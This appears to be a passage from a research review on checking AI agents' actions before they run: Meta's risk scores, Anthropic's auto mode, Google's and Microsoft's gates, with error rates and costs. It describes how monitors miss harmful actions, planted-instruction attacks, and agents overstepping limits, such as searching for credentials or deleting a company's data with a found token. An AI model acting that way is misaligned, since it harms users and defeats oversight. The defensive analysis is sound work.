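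Tri-Guard also raised false alarms. On a separate set of harmless tasks, the refusal rate rose from 0–4% without a check to 12–19% with Tri-Guard.

### What checking costs

Checking every action uses many more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On HarnessAudit, the gate increased the average per task from about 135,000 to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. On the household tasks, it used 3.2 times as many. Even optional advice doubled the total on HarnessAudit. Much of the increase comes from resending the history and safety rules with every check, and from the agent planning again after a block.

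Sun and colleagues found that an average step took 1.9 seconds without Tri-Guard and 7.0 seconds with it, and the slowest took 27.5 seconds. Over a run of 13 steps, that adds about a minute. This delay hardly matters for an agent that works overnight, but people waiting for a reply would notice it.

Developers can reduce these costs by pairing a fast check, such as the one Lin and colleagues built, with a slower one for doubtful cases. *SafeHarbor* compares each request with stored harmful patterns and safe exceptions, and uses deeper reasoning only for ambiguous cases. This saves money without reducing safety only if the fast check correctly identifies the doubtful cases. It might, for example, approve a delete request that looks routine without sending it to the slower check.

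Ruined tasks may be a bigger drawback of checking actions than the computing it requires. Suppose one run in 1,000 would cause harm, and a check prevents half of these harms but ruins 5% of the harmless runs. Over 2,000 runs, the check would prevent one harm on average and ruin about 100 tasks. That is worth it if the harm is losing a company's only database, but not if it is misfiling a document.

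Vasudev and colleagues advise operators to run 50 to 100 tasks with and without the check before deploying it. A trial of that size would reveal a large drop in completed tasks. But if only one run in 1,000 is harmful, the trial would probably contain no harmful runs, so operators would have to measure the safety benefit on tasks with hazards built in.

### Whether better predictors would close the gap

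The developers of predictive guardrails could reply that these experiments used weak forecasts and untrained agents, and good evidence supports them. On IS-Bench, built by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o took 17% of the precautions needed before a risky step when it was given only a general reminder about safety. When it was given the exact conditions to meet, it took 94%, and the share of tasks it completed safely doubled from 34% to 68%. If a model from 2024 could act on precise information about hazards, current agents should be able to as well. Gemini's improvement with the sandbox also supports this.

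However, those lists contained more than a forecast normally does. Each condition named the remedy as well as the hazard, such as having the stove off after use, and the test checked the same condition. The agents also had the list before they started planning, so nobody had to interrupt them. In the power strip case, the forecast was right and the agent followed the advice, but the advice was impossible to carry out.

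Better forecasts alone would probably recover only part of the loss. Qwen and GLM gained nothing from observed results, and the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested would have recovered from fewer than one in five failures even with perfect warnings. When Xiong and colleagues gave their guardrail the true continuation of each run, it still failed to stop most of the remaining harm.

Training could help with the rest. Qian and colleagues propose rewarding agents for simulating several options and penalizing needless repetition, though they haven't tested this. Wang and colleagues' pitfall model improved after practising alongside an agent, and Tri-Guard learned to give usable feedback without any change to the agents it guarded. Training a checking model to suggest a step the agent can take, such as listing a volume's contents before deleting it, may do more to make actions safer than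 raising the model's recall by another few points.

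## Evidence from checks already in use

Nearly all the results so far come from benchmarks, in which researchers choose the tasks and supply the hazards. Meta has evidence from actual use, because it predicts which changes to its software will cause an outage and finds out afterwards which ones did. More recently, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have released checks on AI agents' actions.

### How past incidents train the predictor

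Meta used to block all changes to its live software at busy times such as Black Friday. This code freeze reduced outages when usage was high and few engineers were available to fix them, but it also held back many harmless changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, a score that estimates how likely each change is to cause a severe incident. Meta holds back only the highest-scoring 5% of changes on weekends, 10% in moderately sensitive periods and 50% in the most sensitive ones.

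The labels come from Meta's reviews of every severe incident, in which experts trace the incident to its cause, often a single code change. Most other researchers in this field guess the faulty change from the later repair, a much noisier method. The data came from one organization within Meta and covered about 1.16 million changes, of which 2,500 (0.2%) caused incidents. The researchers trained their models on changes up to May 2023 and tested them on changes from that July to early October, so all the training data came from before the test period.

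Meta's existing score came from a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that combined about a dozen facts, such as the number of files changed, whether those files had caused incidents before, and how many changes the author had made. The formula didn't use the code itself, so it might flag a change that only added a comment to a risky file. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to read each change with its title and test plan, and to answer 1 if the change had caused an incident and 0 if it hadn't. The new score was the probability that the model gave to "1".

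The table shows the share of incidents each method would have caught. The last column is calculated from the size of the test set, which had 305 incidents among 181,052 changes.

| Changes held back | Random choice | Regression | Best language model | Changes held back per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
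| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

The score is much better than chance, but its precision is below 1% at every setting. Meta can accept this because a false alarm does little harm. Someone whose change is flagged can wait until the sensitive period ends, make the change safer, or ask a manager for an exception.

The best model also worked in a second organization whose changes it had not seen. It caught 39.4% of 160 incidents when 10% of changes were held back. The regression already in use there caught 26.3%.

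The language models in this study are several generations old. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the score's current target, which is to catch 60% of incidents while flagging 10% of changes. A score that met this target would still miss two in five incidents.

Amazon's Prime Video reports far better results. It still freezes all changes during live events, although only about 5% of changes have historically caused incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tested a model on the company's data from 2024. The model flagged 79% of the changes that caused incidents, and 93% of its flags were correct. If 5% of the test changes caused incidents, it wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of the harmless ones. If incidents were more common in the test than in normal work, the model would raise more false alarms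 per incident in use than it did in the test. The next step is a trial in which the model scores changes during live events but nobody acts on the scores.

### What happened once Meta used the score

Adams and colleagues report what happened when Meta used the score to decide which code changes could skip human review. Meta needed a way to do this because the number of changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the increase.

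A change written by an AI system has to pass three checks:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, along with any source of changes that lacks a good safety record.
2. The risk score has to be among the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% for sources that have earned more trust.
3. A language model reads the change and sorts each part into a category, such as removing unused code or correcting a comment. If it finds any sign of risk, a person has to review the change.

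Changes that pass all three go live after a delay in which people can still object. The system, called RADAR, had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the live software. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth of the usual one. Meta also relaxed the score's threshold from the lowest 25% to the lowest 50% with no apparent loss of safety.

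The risk score probably accounts for only part of this result. In the 2024 test, the lower-scoring half of the changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, so its incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. For that ratio to fall from an eighth to a fiftieth, either the score must have improved greatly or the other checks must have removed many risky changes. One organization within Meta set the score's threshold for bots so loosely that it relied on the language model's review instead.

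Adams and colleagues point out that their comparison isn't a causal estimate. RADAR selects simple changes, which would have caused few incidents under any form of review. If other changes cause two incidents per thousand, then at a fiftieth of that rate all the changes that went live would have caused only about 13 incidents, too few to show reliably whether the looser threshold made any difference.

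Engineers also wanted to know why Meta's model rated their changes as risky. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried highlighting the parts of a change that received the most attention from the model. On changes that had caused real outages, the top two highlighted blocks covered the lines at fault 54% of the time and took up 26% of the changed lines on average. This narrows the search, but it doesn't tell the engineer what will break or how. The researchers also don't claim that the highlighted lines are the reason for the score.

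### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve each command. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and probably read many of them only briefly. In auto mode, a checking model decides instead. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

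In the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. A model checks most other actions, such as shell commands, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Including both made the model worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. This result supports judging an action before reading the agent's reasons for it, although Anthropic removed the explanations and tool results together, so their separate effects are unclear.

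The model has to work out what the action would really do, compare it with more than twenty rules and decide whether the user authorized it. The rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, switching off logs and searching for usable credentials. A quick yes-or-no check comes first, and the model reasons at length only about the actions this check flags. If the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

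| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff: harmless ones blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the two stages together would catch about 8 of them and raise about 40 false alarms. About one warning in six would be correct, compared with about one in ninety for the quick check alone. The low false alarm rate makes the system practical, but achieving it means catching somewhat fewer harmful actions.

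The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test doesn't include dangers that nobody noticed.

Anthropic has since compared auto mode with people. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request for approval in each session contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 requests. They might have taken more care with their own data than they did in the test environment. The commands were also meant to look dangerous, so the study doesn't show whether auto mode can spot a harmful action that looks routine.

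Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026, and another model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they did. Also, if the safety system flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

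More information seems to have helped the checking model. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the model more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The model's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also did better on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

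A separate evaluation of planted instructions provides little evidence of how well auto mode prevents attacks, because almost none succeeded without it. On average, only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode or any other added safeguard. With auto mode, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested.

An outside test gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an experiment with 128 scenarios based on four maintenance jobs, such as clearing out old code branches or cancelling a job. The scenarios varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of the 142 actions labelled harmful and blocked 20% of the 111 harmless ones.

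Part of the difference comes from the rules about which actions get checked. The reported rates imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the checking model. The model still missed 70% of the actions it should have caught among those it checked. The scenarios deliberately included unclear requests, and another Claude model labeled the actions with some human verification. Those labels may reflect a stricter view of what the user had authorized, which could explain much of the remaining difference. This is a second-hand account of a test on an older model and shouldn't replace Anthropic's figures, but it suggests that the miss rate can be far above 17% when it is hard to tell what the user has permitted.

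### Google's policy engine and Microsoft's decision model

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a check for companies that run their own agents. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. Before each tool call, a language model receives the user's request, the conversation, the rules, a list of available tools and the proposed call. The call passes only if the model decides that it matches what the user wanted and obeys the rules, though the administrator can switch off the first test.

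The result is either "allow" or "deny". A gateway removes a denied call from the acting model's reply before the agent can run it, and the agent gets an explanation it can pass on to the user. The product is still at an early stage, and Google Cloud's *gcloud beta ai semantic-governance-policies create* warns that the command for creating rules may change without notice. Google's overview doesn't report how often the engine blocks permitted calls or lets forbidden ones through.

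Microsoft's Decision-1 is a general model for questions with a fixed set of answers. It gives a probability for each answer and writes no explanation. Jaloza (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1*, reports that it was the most accurate model in a comparison across 36 benchmarks. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) shows how to put it in front of an agent's tools. The model sees the user's task, the material the agent has read and the proposed action. It answers five questions in a single request:

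- Is the action within the scope of the task?
- Is it destructive?
- Does it come from an instruction planted in something the agent read?
- Is the risk low, medium, high or critical?
- Should the system allow the action, ask a person or block it?

An ordinary program compares the probabilities with thresholds, adds a fixed rule check, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person. In one example, the user requests a $45 refund and the agent proposes $450. A check takes about a tenth of a second, so it could run before every tool call.

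The article demonstrates this gate on five scenarios, too few to estimate an error rate. The closest published figures are for a different task, in which Decision-1 judges whether finished answers are good or bad. Kim and Qardahji (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, found that it caught 78% of the bad answers and passed 70% of the good ones. At these rates, it would stop about 3,000 of every 10,000 harmless tool calls. Tool calls may be easier to judge, but that would need to be tested.

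Kim and Qardahji also warn that the model's probability differs from the chance that its verdict is right. An answer passes only if the model gives it at least a 75% probability of being good. An answer given 65% therefore fails, and if the model is well calibrated, that verdict is wrong about two times in three. Near the cutoff, 51% of the verdicts were correct. Operators who want a cautious gate have to accept such errors, and they should choose the threshold by how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

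Microsoft (2026) has since released a faster successor, Decision-1.1, which averaged 78.8% accuracy on 102 varied benchmarks. That average is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a delete command.

### Foreseeing harm and checking permission

The systems differ in how far they predict harm and how far they only check whether an action is permitted.

| System | Consequences it estimates | What it compares the action with |
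|---|---|---|
| Meta's risk score | Whether the change will cause an incident | Nothing |
| Meta's language-model review | Bugs, slowdowns and security holes | Safe and risky kinds of change |
| Anthropic's auto mode | What the action would do when run | Rules and the user's messages |
| Google's policy engine | None directly | Rules and the user's request |
| Microsoft's gatekeeper | Whether the action is destructive, and how risky it is | The user's task |

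Only Meta's risk score is purely a forecast, and its error rates look much worse than auto mode's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meta because the changes that caused its incidents had already passed human review and automatic tests, which removed many obvious mistakes before scoring. An agent's commands usually haven't been filtered this way. Even so, the gap suggests that checking an action against rules and a request is easier than predicting the action's effects.

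Success at the easier task gives some support to the claim about anticipation, because a model has to know what a command will do to apply a rule against irreversible loss. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Current models can evidently foresee the direct effects of many familiar commands.

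That covers only a short horizon and well-known dangers. People had already seen agents search for credentials or delete the wrong branches, and they wrote rules against both. One of these rules might well have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file. The checking model wouldn't have needed any information about the backups. Blocking the deletion would have helped the company as much as a correct forecast, but most of the foresight would have come from the people who wrote the rule.

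An action can be harmful even when it breaks no rule and serves the user's purpose. Xiong and colleagues describe a driver update that belongs to the user's task but breaks software from an earlier job. Comparing the update with the user's request would only confirm that it is part of the task. A check with a low error rate on unauthorized actions could therefore still have a high error rate on harmful ones.

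### How much each field can learn from experience

Meta had 2,500 incidents that experts had traced to particular changes, while Anthropic's test of real actions that went too far had only 52 examples. Attacks written for a test can partly make up for a shortage of real examples, but they cover only the dangers their writers thought of. Google and Microsoft probably see even less of what happens after an agent acts, because their customers' agents act on the customers' own systems.

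Mistakes are also easier to learn from at Meta. People notice an outage, experts find the change that caused it, and the company can use that example for training. RADAR also requires automated tools to have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days before their changes can skip review. But when an agent deletes the wrong file, its user may not notice for weeks, or may repair the damage and tell nobody. Anthropic's figures on harm in real sessions came from a model's reading of the records, so they would not include damage that appeared only later.

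Actions that a gate blocks permanently provide little evidence in either field. Meta partly avoids this problem because an author can deploy a held-back change once the sensitive period ends. When an agent's command is blocked, the agent usually finds another way to do the job, so the original command never runs and nobody finds out whether the warning was right. A user's override shows only that the user wanted the action. Companies could run a sample of blocked commands in a sandbox to find out more.

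New code changes at Meta also resemble past ones more closely. The same files change repeatedly, and a file that caused an incident before is more likely to cause another. But this resemblance fades with time, so Abreu and colleagues expect their models to need regular retraining. Prime Video's services change so quickly that its researchers left out historical information. The growth in code written by agents is another reason to retrain.

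Agents work on thousands of systems, and the models behind them change every few months. An error rate measured on Anthropic's staff may not hold for a hospital or a bank. Microsoft advises developers to test Decision-1 and its thresholds on examples from their own work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move*). Measuring false alarms is easy, since a few days of ordinary work can supply thousands of harmless actions. Measuring recall takes far longer. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an operator would have to examine about 52,000 actions to collect as many real examples of harmful actions as Anthropic had.
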